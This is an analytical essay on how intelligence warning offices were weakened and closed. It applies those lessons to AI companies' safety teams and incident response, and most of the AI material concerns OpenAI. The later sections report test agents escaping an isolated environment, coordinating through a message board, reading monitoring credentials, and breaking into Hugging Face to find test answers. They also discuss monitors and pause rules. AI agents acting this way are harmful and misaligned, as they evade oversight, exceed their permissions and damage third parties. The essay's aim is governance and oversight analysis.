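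Pherson recommends preparing a senior policymaker through the deputy who works most closely with him. The warner first finds out from the deputy whether the policymaker is already thinking about the problem, and asks for help in working out what could be done about it. They then see the policymaker together, and the warner describes the threat while the deputy presents the options. In the border example, someone the leader barely knows would tell him about a 10 percent chance of invasion, and someone he trusts would tell him about a cheap way to get citizens out. The deputy may soften the warning or decide that the leader is too busy to hear it, so the warner still needs the right to see the leader alone.

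## Why warning offices are weakened and closed

A warning staff needs years to earn a leader's trust and build a record. The United States has closed its central warning body three times since 1975, and after the last closure did not replace it with anything similar.

| Body | Years | Size | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch Committee, with the National Indications Center | 1950–75 | 25 people at the center | Strategic Warning Staff |
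| Strategic Warning Staff | 1975–82 | 10 analysts planned | National Warning Staff, under the warning officer |
| National Intelligence Officer for Warning, with the National Warning Staff from 1982 | 1979–2011 | One officer and a small staff (a 1981 memo proposed 6) | No central warning body |

### Three closures in Washington

Even before the Watch Committee and its center missed the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973, critics quoted by Marchio called them "isolated and obsolete", and a 1972 Defense Department study called for a drastic restructuring. After the war, William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, told the agency heads that the committee had been busy with small problems and was neglecting the major ones it existed to watch.

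The Strategic Warning Staff's job was therefore limited to warning of military action by the Soviet Union, its Warsaw Pact allies, China or North Korea. Colby created the alert memorandum for coups, regional wars and other crises. The National Intelligence Officers for each region usually wrote these short, explicit warnings to senior officials.

The staff was little more than a year old when a senior CIA official argued that it wasn't equipped to warn of war and should lose that duty. Three colleagues, including the staff's former director, replied that this was premature. Then the Shah's government in Iran began to collapse, and in November 1978 the press reported that President Carter had complained to his aides about the failure to warn him. A House committee had already called for a senior official to lead warning work, and the agencies created the National Intelligence Officer for Warning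 in May 1979.

That left a warning officer and a separate warning staff. In January 1981 the officer's assistant circulated a memo, "Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning Staff", with six options, from enlarging the staff to abolishing it. The assistant recommended replacing it with six professionals at CIA headquarters who would work for the warning officer and write alternative explanations of emerging crises. The Director adopted something close to this in October 1982, so the second closure was mostly a transfer.

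James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, abolished both the warning officer's post and the warning staff in 2011. His new managers for each region and subject may have been one reason, and an efficiency review may have been another. FAS's *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized* quotes Clapper as saying that he would reduce or eliminate functions "not required by law or executive order" that were not core missions. He didn't name the warning officer in that statement, but the post fitted the description fairly well. It was created by a Director's directive, whereas Congress, as Kojm points out, created the national centers for counterterrorism and counterproliferation by statute. Marchio adds that the warning officer's role had already shrunk after September 2001, when the agencies concentrated on terrorism.

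The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate gave up its separate deputy for warning, apparently without publishing a reason, but it continued its warning work. Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, still identified himself as a member of the directorate's Defense Warning Staff in June 2025.

### The United Nations office

The United Nations also had a warning office for five years. In 1987 Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar set up the Office for Research and the Collection of Information under James Jonah, a senior official from Sierra Leone. The office was supposed to warn the Secretary-General early of conflicts and refugee movements, and to combine information that several departments held separately. It had no spies and relied largely on news reports and what governments and UN staff chose to pass on. Some American conservatives nevertheless suspected that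 it would provide cover for Soviet espionage.

The office also had to help with the Secretary-General's speeches and other routine work, which left less time for warning. Pérez de Cuéllar left at the end of 1991. His successor, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, closed the office within months and moved its functions into a new Department of Political Affairs.

The merger was defensible because the UN had several political offices with overlapping duties. It would also be unfair to blame the closure for the UN's failure in Rwanda in 1994, because headquarters had a warning and did too little in response. In January of that year, the commander of the peacekeepers there had cabled headquarters about an informant's report of plans to kill Tutsi. A UN warning office does face a difficulty that a national service does not, since any country it warns about is probably a UN member and can object to the office's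 budget.

### Borrowed analysts

The Strategic Warning Staff depended on seven agencies for its ten analysts. In March 1975 its director reported that the Army's analyst was on duty and that the State Department's and the Navy's would arrive soon. In October the staff had nobody from State, the Army or the Navy, so at least three of the ten posts were empty. State had complained that the new mission was too narrow and that the Defense Department had too much control over it, but State might have had more influence if it had sent an analyst.

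An agency can lose by lending a good analyst to the warning staff even when the government as a whole gains. Suppose she is worth 10 units a year to her own agency and 20 to the whole government if she joins the warning staff. If the seven agencies share that benefit equally, hers gets back about 3 units and loses 7, while the government gains 10. The agency would do better to leave the post empty or send someone it will hardly miss. The records of 1975 show that agencies left posts empty. They don't show how good the analysts who did arrive were, so the common complaint that agencies keep their best people is plausible but unproven here.

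The problem continued under the staff's successor, the National Warning Staff. In 1992 the DCI Task Force found that this staff was "not now staffed or positioned" to play a major role in warning.

### Nothing that readers would miss

In an ordinary month, the Strategic Warning Staff produced one report and a weekly list of things for collectors to watch. It could also issue a formal notice if one of its assigned adversaries seemed to be considering war, but had no occasion to in its first two months. The regional officers thought the weekly list was more useful to collectors in the field than to analysts in Washington.

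The regional officers had the better product, the alert memorandum. General George Brown, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, read every one himself, according to his staff. He reportedly read the warning staff's monthly report closely too. But Colby's advisers urged him to discourage the warning staff from publishing anything daily, because a daily paper would take too many people. The advice made sense for a staff created to be free of daily reporting, but it also meant that few officials would notice right away if the staff were gone.

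Responsibility for the alert memorandum passed to the warning officer in 1979, when the memorandum was already less valuable. McManis, then the warning officer, wrote in *Situation Report on Warning* (1983) that it was the only official vehicle for warning and suffered from "bad reputation and disuse". He thought a telephone call from the Director to the Chairman would always carry more weight. He and the Director, William Casey, had agreed that he should work on problems of process, so he started seminars, helped to plan training courses and brought the heads of Washington's operations centers together for two days. These may have been the most useful things one officer could do, but the president would hardly have noticed if they had stopped.

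### Rivals in the regional offices

Regional offices could oppose a dedicated warning staff without denying that warning mattered, because they could say they were already doing it. When officials planned the Strategic Warning Staff in 1974, some argued that worldwide warning was too big a job for a small staff and belonged to existing offices, including the regional intelligence officers. So the staff got a narrow mission, warning of war, and its superiors later praised it for staying out of smaller crises. In 1976 a CIA critic of the staff applied the same argument to that mission, saying that warning of war was also every agency's responsibility.

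The 1979 directive that served as the warning officer's charter made him the focal point for warning, but it also made all the agencies and their personnel responsible for detecting threats and raising the alarm promptly. A regional office that didn't want him writing about its countries could cite the second provision against him. Clapper's managers strengthened that argument in 2011.

### Founders leave

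Colby left in January 1976, and the deputy and the staff director who had worked on his reforms moved on too. The Director's job passed to George Bush and then to Stansfield Turner in little more than a year, while the agencies were also dealing with the aftermath of two congressional investigations. From August 1976, the agencies issued no alert memoranda for more than two years, even though Somalia invaded Ethiopia and unrest began in Iran in 1977.

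Robert Gates had even less time to protect his work, because he set out his elaborate procedure for warning reports in July 1992 and left office the following January. The UN office closed within a few months of losing its founder.

Manosevitz complains that Gentry and Gordon don't make clear whether events or strong personalities drove such changes in the American system. Both did in the 1970s, when public failures over Israel and Iran led to new warning offices, and one of these was neglected once its sponsor left. A new director has little to gain from his predecessor's warning office until something goes wrong.

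### Insurance and the yearly budget

In 1978 an official paper described the Strategic Warning Staff as the Director's "insurance" against another Pearl Harbor. This is a good reason to have such a staff but an awkward one to offer at budget time. If the disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year, the chance that it won't happen during an official's four years in the job is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

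Four times out of five, then, an official who closes the office will save the money and see no harm come of it.

A warning that prevents a disaster does little to help the warning office because, as Grabo put it, "a non-event attracts no attention". Colby had this problem with the alert memoranda. He recalled that they produced some false alarms and many solid warnings in the first year or so, and that officials sometimes acted to stop the predicted event, which he admitted was "not a statistically satisfying effect".

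Current intelligence is easier to defend than warning when budgets are set, because if an agency cuts the people who write the morning report, a senior official will complain within the week.

### Perhaps they added little

All these explanations rest on the assumption that the offices were useful. A simpler explanation may be that they performed poorly. The Watch Committee's mistake about the October 1973 war, for example, is enough to explain its closure.

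The case against the later bodies is weaker. A 1975 survey found that senior officials read the alert memoranda and thought the basic idea was sound, though regional officers had usually written the memoranda. Officials' praise for the warning officer in 1992 is better evidence, as is his warning about Kuwait. But that was about twenty years before his post disappeared, and the office could have got much worse in that time. Nobody seems to have published an assessment of its last decade.

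Counting failures before and after a warning office closes won't show whether the office helped. Suppose an office raises the share of crises that the agencies warn of from 60 to 70 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a historian would need about 350 crises with an office and 350 without one to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At five crises a year, it would take 140 years to accumulate those 700 cases.

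It would be much quicker to compare the office with the regular publications crisis by crisis and see which warned of the danger first. If one was clearly first in each of 20 crises, and the office was first in 15 of them, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 4 percent of the time. The historian would also have to count false alarms, because an office that warned about every country every week would always be first.

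Researchers have already done something similar with the President's Daily Brief, the agencies' morning report to the president. National Intelligence University's *Proceedings of NIU's Intelligence Studies Summit 2025* (2025) summarizes a study in which Austin Carson compared 5,000 of the briefs with 370,000 *New York Times* articles on foreign affairs. The brief mentioned a country several months before a coup attempt there, and the newspaper only two days before. The brief's lead was smaller where the newspaper had a foreign bureau. In the same volume, Thomas Dolan scored the estimates in briefs from 1960 to 1980 and found that those about current events were more likely to be right than those about the future.

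The method used to compare the brief with the newspaper would also work for comparing the warning office's papers with the brief. Many documents from the 1970s are public, including some alert memoranda, but there were only 15 memoranda in the first year and 23 between late 1978 and the winter of 1981. Judging the 2011 closure would require the warning officer's later papers, most of which are presumably still secret.

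Even a complete record of an office's results could mislead. If the Strategic Warning Staff added little in 1975, the reason may be that three of its ten positions were vacant. Agencies that withhold analysts from an office can later cite its thin output as a reason to close it. A fair test would therefore compare the office's results with its staffing in each year. If it did no better when fully staffed, the critics would be right that the office itself added little.

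On present evidence, poor performance explains the 1975 closure, and a wish to simplify the organization explains most of what happened in 1982. There is too little evidence to say whether the warning officer was still useful in 2011, but the post was easy to abolish because it had no basis in statute.

### Cuts since August 2025

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which had housed the warning officer, has since become much smaller. Tulsi Gabbard, then its director, announced a reorganization on 20 August 2025. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that ODNI had nearly 2,000 employees in February and about 1,500 by mid-August, and planned to go down to 1,300, a cut of roughly 35 percent from February. ODNI advertised savings of more than $700 million a year and a reduction of over 40 percent, probably counted from a different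 starting point.

There was no central warning post left to cut. The closest equivalent was the Strategic Futures Group, the National Intelligence Council's long-range forecasting arm, which Gabbard decided to close. The group studied trends over many years and didn't warn leaders that a particular invasion might be coming, but like a warning office, it did work that nobody needed by the next morning. ODNI noted in its fact sheet that the group's main role was to produce one report, *Global Trends*, every four years.

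The official reason was political bias. NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She's Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office's Staff* quotes the fact sheet's claim that the group's draft for 2025 broke professional standards to promote "a political agenda" contrary to the president's priorities. Straight Arrow's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* observes that ending the report also raises questions about politics in intelligence. Outsiders can't judge the accusation without seeing the draft. If the draft was biased, that was a reason to reject it and perhaps to replace its authors, but hardly enough reason to stop looking that far ahead.

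Gabbard also broke up or reduced three specialized centers. According to Nextgov's *US spy chief announces plans to shrink ODNI* (2025), they dealt with foreign influence operations, weapons proliferation and biosecurity, and cyber threats, and their core functions were to move into the National Intelligence Council and the directorate that oversees the regional managers. This could help the specialists, who would work more closely with people who know the countries concerned. It also repeats the risk taken in 2011 that people with other duties will not give a threat enough attention.

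Training may suffer as well. Gentry and Gordon had designed and taught a certificate in strategic warning at National Intelligence University. The fact sheet announced that the university would no longer be a separate institution and that its intelligence programmes would move to the National Defense University. National Intelligence University's press was still operating in the spring of 2026, when it published Marchio's book.

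Calls to rebuild central warning have continued for years. Weinbaum and colleagues devoted a chapter to "reconstituting" it in 2018, Gentry argued in the title of a March 2025 article that a revival was needed, and Marchio wanted the agencies to review their readiness to warn. As of October 2026, there is no public sign that the government has restored the warning officer or created an equivalent. A director could create the post with a signature, as in 1979, and a later director could abolish it the same way. Congress could make the post harder to abolish by writing it into law, but a statute gives only limited protection, since Gabbard cut back the proliferation center in 2025 even though it had a statutory basis.

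## Organizing warning about AI risk

Companies that build advanced AI also have to decide who should warn their leaders about unlikely disasters. The researchers who train and test a model resemble line analysts, because they know it best but have deadlines to meet. A separate safety team resembles a warning staff. OpenAI is a well-documented case. It has created several such teams since 2023 and broken up most of them.

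### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how to control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into broader research. Researchers there took over the team's work. Less than ten days later, the company announced a Safety and Security Committee, which gave directors more oversight and was to send recommendations to the full board after 90 days.

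OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how well it and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, according to Gizmodo.

In early 2026 OpenAI also broke up its Mission Alignment team and reassigned its seven members. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, counts this as the loss of a second core safety unit, though OpenAI called it a "routine reorganisation". But Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the story, says the team's purpose was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. On that description the team was hardly a warning staff, so its closure is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles warnings.

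OpenAI's Preparedness team came much closer. It assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change is that Dylan Scandinaro left his post as head of preparedness. He stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI.

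The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest, since in both, senior people in separate subjects do the work. Constantin complains that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI says Jain does, but she also runs the rest of the company's safety work. Clapper's regional managers raised the same doubt in 2011.

### Closer to research

On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving and that the company's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

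Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He also said the company was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, defending the later changes to preparedness in similar terms, with a promise of "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development."

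This is the case for line analysts applied to AI, and it has some force. The people training a model are likely to be the first to notice it behaving strangely. A safety team that first sees the model a week before launch can do little except approve it or start a dispute. However, the faster schedule that Chen described could also crowd out attention to rare dangers, as daily reporting does in an intelligence agency. A researcher facing a deadline has a good reason to put off looking into an odd result.

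Some former employees thought safety had lost influence. Leike complained when he resigned that safety had taken second place to attractive products (Adnkronos, *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that people who concentrated on AGI safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized". He said his own worries began before November 2023, when the board fired chief executive Sam Altman and soon took him back. Three directors who cared about AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo admitted he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

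The number of people who resign in protest is a problem in itself, even though they are not a representative sample of the staff. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Joshua Achiam of the former Mission Alignment team, ethics chief Chloé Bakalar and former safety leader Sandhini Agarwal among those who had recently left. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety to release products faster. Even if every departure had an innocent explanation, each new head of safety has to win the leaders' trust again.

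The reporting line matters too, because Glaese answers for both research and safety, so a warning that would stop an important research project goes to someone who is responsible for the project. Banks did better in the financial crisis when their risk officers reported to the board, and the Columbia investigators wanted NASA's safety staff to be independent for much the same reason. However, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from across the company, which makes recommendations to management, and a board-level Safety and Security Committee, which provides independent oversight. Either group could hear a warning that research leaders had rejected, if somebody brought it to them.

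### Three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed a way to divide this work in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2022). He borrowed the model from banks and other large companies. In an AI company it would look roughly like this:

1. The teams that build and release models own the risks their work creates and have to manage them.
2. Specialists in risk, safety and compliance advise those teams, monitor them and challenge their judgments.
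3. Internal auditors, who are independent of management, check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs and report to the board.

Schuett argued that the model could reveal risks nobody was managing and help directors to oversee executives. It is a mixed arrangement with an auditor added. Intelligence agencies have usually lacked an auditor, and Gates's six-monthly reviews were about the nearest they came to having one. An auditor could ask how many warnings the safety team had raised in the past year and what had happened to each. But audits take place every few months at most, so an auditor would be more useful for preventing future missed warnings than for catching a current one in time.

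Schuett later argued in a paper that the leading AI developers need an internal audit function. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, adopted a similar division. Companies that sign it are expected to assign responsibility for overseeing the gravest risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. The code is only a start, because a company can comply on paper and still leave its specialists too weak to challenge anyone.

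Anthropic, the maker of Claude, relied more on one person. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, required a Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the company followed its safety rules. Staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and the officer had to tell the board promptly about any that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied more on committees. The company would test models for early signs of dangerous abilities, and when a model reached an alert threshold, one or more internal councils would review the response plan.

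A named officer, unlike a member of a council, cannot assume that someone else is handling a warning. A council may be harder for a chief executive to overrule, and it keeps operating when one member resigns. Both schemes were better suited to planned tests than to surprises. If a test shows that a model can help make a weapon, the company knows which form to fill in and who must read it. But it may have no form for reporting a model that starts doing something nobody thought to test for.

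### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had such a surprise in 2026 while testing how well its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) could hack into computer systems. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the tests. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI's report gives the dates.

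| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal system, which becomes a message board | |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and some forbidden internet access | The activity continues in June |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to a hacking test and the board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
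| 5 July | After a breakdown, responders find that the internal system has been compromised | OpenAI repairs the system and resumes hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads responders to evidence linking the agents to the breach | OpenAI stops the tests and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announces its role |

Somebody at OpenAI noticed the message board about two weeks after it began. When OpenAI later found evidence connecting its agents with Hugging Face, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. Most of the delay came between the first sighting and the discovery of that evidence. OpenAI had about 46 days to act on the warning between the first sighting and the start of the break-in, and it took another nine days to stop the tests.

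The three missed chances were rather different. In May a team saw strange behaviour, but as late as 5 and 6 July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or grasp its significance. OpenAI says that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognizing it can take several specialist teams. As with the freight wagons, responsibility was split, in this case among alignment researchers, security engineers and the people running the tests.

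In June, by contrast, people on call investigated an alert, understood much of what was happening, and made a decision. The warning succeeded by Proctor's standard because it led to a distinct decision. That decision was bad in hindsight, but it may have seemed reasonable at the time because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose 1 test in 200 involves a real escape, and this kind of alert occurs in 90 percent of escapes but also in 60 percent of harmless tests. The alert multiplies the odds of an escape by only 1.5, raising the probability from 0.5 to about 0.75 percent. In an ordinary office network, where the same alert might occur on 3 percent of harmless days, it would multiply the odds by 30, raising the probability from 0.5 to 13 percent. If an escape is 100 times as harmful as stopping a test, the staff should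 stop whenever the probability exceeds 1 percent. They should therefore act on the alert in the office but not in the test environment.

But the staff also knew about the message board, which was not part of the test. If agents were ten times as likely to build one before an escape as in a harmless test, the probability of an escape would rise to about 7 percent, and the staff should have stopped the test. The case for stopping would have been even stronger if they had shared evidence with the team that had seen forbidden internet access in May.

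In July, responders treated the system's compromise as a security fault. They repaired the system, reported a flaw to the software's maker, and let hacking tests resume two days after taking the system offline. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. The repairs had closed one way out but had not changed the agents' tendency to look for others. An alignment researcher might have been more worried about that tendency than about the flaw.

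Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained an attack by an unknown AI agent, notified law enforcement and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. The attack was easier for Hugging Face to notice because it does not usually have hundreds of agents practising attacks on its network.

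Outsiders also took time to learn how early the trouble had begun. Soon after the announcement, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* dated the first bad behaviour to 9 July and OpenAI's discovery of it to a week or more later. In late August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff had seen signs in May and June.

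OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Those signals look clearer now than they did then, because the company later reviewed millions of records of its models' work, while in May the team had only what it happened to see. To judge the staff fairly, we would need to know how many equally odd things they saw that spring and which turned out not to matter.

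The July reorganization can't have caused these mistakes, because the signs in May and June came before it. At that time OpenAI still had a separate head of preparedness and a head of safety systems who did not report to Glaese. Like the Watch Committee in 1973, they did not prevent the failure. But assessing what models can do is a different job from watching tests as they run, so the failure is only weak evidence against a dedicated team. It is stronger evidence that a company with safety specialists also needs to decide whom to call when a warning comes on a Saturday night.

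### The Medicare portal

In another incident involving OpenAI, an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

Without the exact days, we can only give a range for each delay. OpenAI took between one and three months to notice, and then between 10 and 40 days to pass the warning on. Both steps were much slower than in the Hugging Face case. A company may need a few days to make sure it has understood what happened and is talking to the right department, but during that time the people who run the portal cannot check it for damage or close the way in.

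Hugging Face had already announced the breach of its systems when OpenAI made the connection, and had confirmed some of the evidence itself, so OpenAI would have found it very hard to stay silent. A company faces no such pressure from a government that doesn't know about an incident. This may not be why OpenAI took longer, but it is a good reason to set a deadline in advance.

The two incidents call for different remedies. Better monitoring might have shortened the delay in June and July over the Medicare portal, but it would have helped less with the message board, which a team had already seen. A deadline for telling outsiders would have made no difference to Hugging Face.

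### A pause unless the alarm is false

OpenAI has changed its procedures since the breach. Automated monitors examine the models' reasoning and actions in training and tests, and the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. The most serious alerts go to people on call at any hour, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

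At OpenAI, a test is supposed to stop if the people on call can't reach a decision, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Under Gates's 1992 rules, agency heads had to answer a warning in writing, but nothing happened if the Director was not persuaded. OpenAI's rule is practical for an AI company because pausing a test for a day causes little disruption and doesn't require evacuating citizens.

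AI agents can still do a lot in an hour. The Decoder cites Hugging Face's finding that the agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days. At that rate, they would complete almost 300 in the hour between an alert and the deadline for a pause. So the rule can limit the damage from a fast attack but can't reliably prevent it.

The rule also depends on what counts as a serious alert. If pauses are frequent and nearly all unnecessary, researchers will press for a narrower definition, and the people on call will be as reluctant to look foolish as the students in the seizure experiment. OpenAI plans to define which behaviours require escalation and which teams must take part in the response, and to make clear who can pause work, isolate a system, notify other companies or approve a restart. These steps would do more than new monitors to address what went wrong in May. They should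 give an employee who notices something odd a definite person to tell, whether or not a monitor has flagged it.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company improved them after studying the incident, so they ought to do well on it. An independent test on incidents the designers had never seen would be more convincing. Relying on software to watch other software is also risky. According to Axios, the agents could read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

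### Warnings from outside

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, had given a more general warning before the breach. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some escapes from test environments. This was strategic warning of a sort, because it gave any company that ran such tests a reason to take the next escape seriously. Nobody could have predicted from it that agents would break into Hugging Face in July.

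Several kinds of outsiders can now look into AI companies or receive reports from them. The table compares their access, independence and the people they can alert.

| | Access | Independence | Whom they can alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research, August 2026 | Six days on OpenAI's premises | Own findings, though OpenAI could redact them | The public |
| Evaluators embedded in companies, pledged in September 2026 | A lasting presence inside | Depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss them | Depends on their agreement with the company |
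| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies agree to share | A government body | British ministers and officials |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models shared under agreements with companies | Part of the Commerce Department | American officials |
| California's incident law | What companies and the public report | A state office receives the reports | The governor and legislature, through yearly summaries |

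After the breach, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents. It wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

The investigation that followed was much shorter. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days in total at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove information from their report, but they said where it had removed anything important to their conclusions. This is a sensible rule for outsiders who have to work with a company's secrets, because readers at least learn where the important gaps are.

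The guest investigators studied why the agents behaved as they did, not why OpenAI's staff let the test continue. OpenAI was still reviewing its own handling of such incidents when its technical report came out. Prosecutors may learn more about the staff's decisions. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents. A state can use a subpoena to compel disclosure, which a guest investigator cannot do, but the subpoena arrives long after a warning would have been useful.

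Embedded evaluators might close that gap. An outsider working at the company in May could have heard about the message board over lunch. Evaluators would need to be able to read raw records without requesting each one, and to go to the board of directors or the government if managers dismissed a warning. The contract should also prevent the company from removing an evaluator over an unwelcome warning. Otherwise the evaluator could end up like Israel's devil's advocate, who had plenty of access but whom nobody was obliged to answer. Staff might also leave warning to the evaluator.

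The British and American institutes have a different weakness. They are best known for testing models before release, but the model that caused most of the damage in July was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Engadget reported that the US government had approved GPT-5.6 shortly before it came out. Some of the agents in the breach used GPT-5.6, but without the safeguards that customers get. Officials who test only the finished product can be right to approve it and still not know about a more dangerous experiment at the same company.

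### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

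It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach meets the law's definition, most of which concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether the breach fits that part. Even if it does, the deadline would have changed nothing, because OpenAI spoke publicly a day after it made the connection. A 15-day limit could have mattered more for an incident like the one in Australia, if OpenAI had known about it before 26 August.

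The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who isn't such a specialist but notices a strange message would have to rely on other laws. If a company spreads safety work across all its teams, it may be unclear which employees the law covers. A company that wants everyone to warn should promise everyone the same protection in its own rules.

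New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A shorter deadline helps staff pass on warnings faster but doesn't help them notice incidents, and a very short one could even give managers a reason not to look too closely.

In autumn 2026, the White House reached an accord with AI companies and the federal government created a new AI post. A senior official in that post could be a useful person to warn, but would need the right to see evidence about unreleased models and a way to reach the president when other advisers disagree. Allen's senior title was not enough in 1990. Unless Congress gives the new post a legal basis, a later administration could abolish it, as Clapper abolished Allen's old post.

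### Where intelligence is a poor guide

An intelligence service watches a foreign army and reports to a leader who would suffer from an invasion. An AI company may itself be the source of the danger, and much of the damage may fall on others. If the company bears only a share s of the loss, precautions pay for it only when

p × s × L > C.

With the numbers from the border example, a company that bears a quarter of the loss gains only half a unit from precautions that cost 1 unit, so it does better without them. Precautions become worthwhile for the company only when the probability of the loss reaches 20 percent, whereas for society they are worthwhile at 5 percent. Even if the company's safety team estimated the probability perfectly and explained it clearly, the chief executive would still have a financial reason to ignore the warning.

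OpenAI did bear some of the loss in July. It had to rebuild systems and shut down a family of research models, and it faced official investigations. Legal liability and fines can increase a company's share of the loss and bring its threshold closer to society's. This argument for outside pressure has no close equivalent in intelligence, where the leader usually wants to prevent the invasion anyway.

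The AI company also holds nearly all the evidence, since few outsiders can see what its unreleased models do until the models attack somebody. If the staff keep quiet, there may be nobody else to give the warning. Before the 1973 war, by contrast, several agencies and countries had their own evidence.

A company can also sometimes profit from delaying a warning, while an official who postpones a warning about an invasion seldom does. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, at a value that CTech put at around $1 trillion, and bad news before such a sale can lower the share price. There is no evidence that this affected how OpenAI handled either incident, and it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face case quickly.

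In other respects, an AI company has an easier job than an intelligence agency. It can stop its own test, while a warning officer can't make a foreign army withdraw. It also has excellent records. OpenAI could reconstruct much of what its agents did to the minute, a level of detail that intelligence analysts usually lack about a foreign general staff. Small incidents, unlike invasions, also happen often enough to learn from, so a company could write down a probability for every alert and check the results each month.

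### A national office

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues, may be the closest thing to a published plan for a national AI warning office. It proposes a clearinghouse to which companies, researchers and others would send evidence of AI abilities they had discovered that have serious consequences for public safety. Some reports would be voluntary and some could be compulsory. The clearinghouse would pass the important ones to government agencies and others who could investigate and respond. This is a mixed arrangement, in which people close to the models would do most of the detection.

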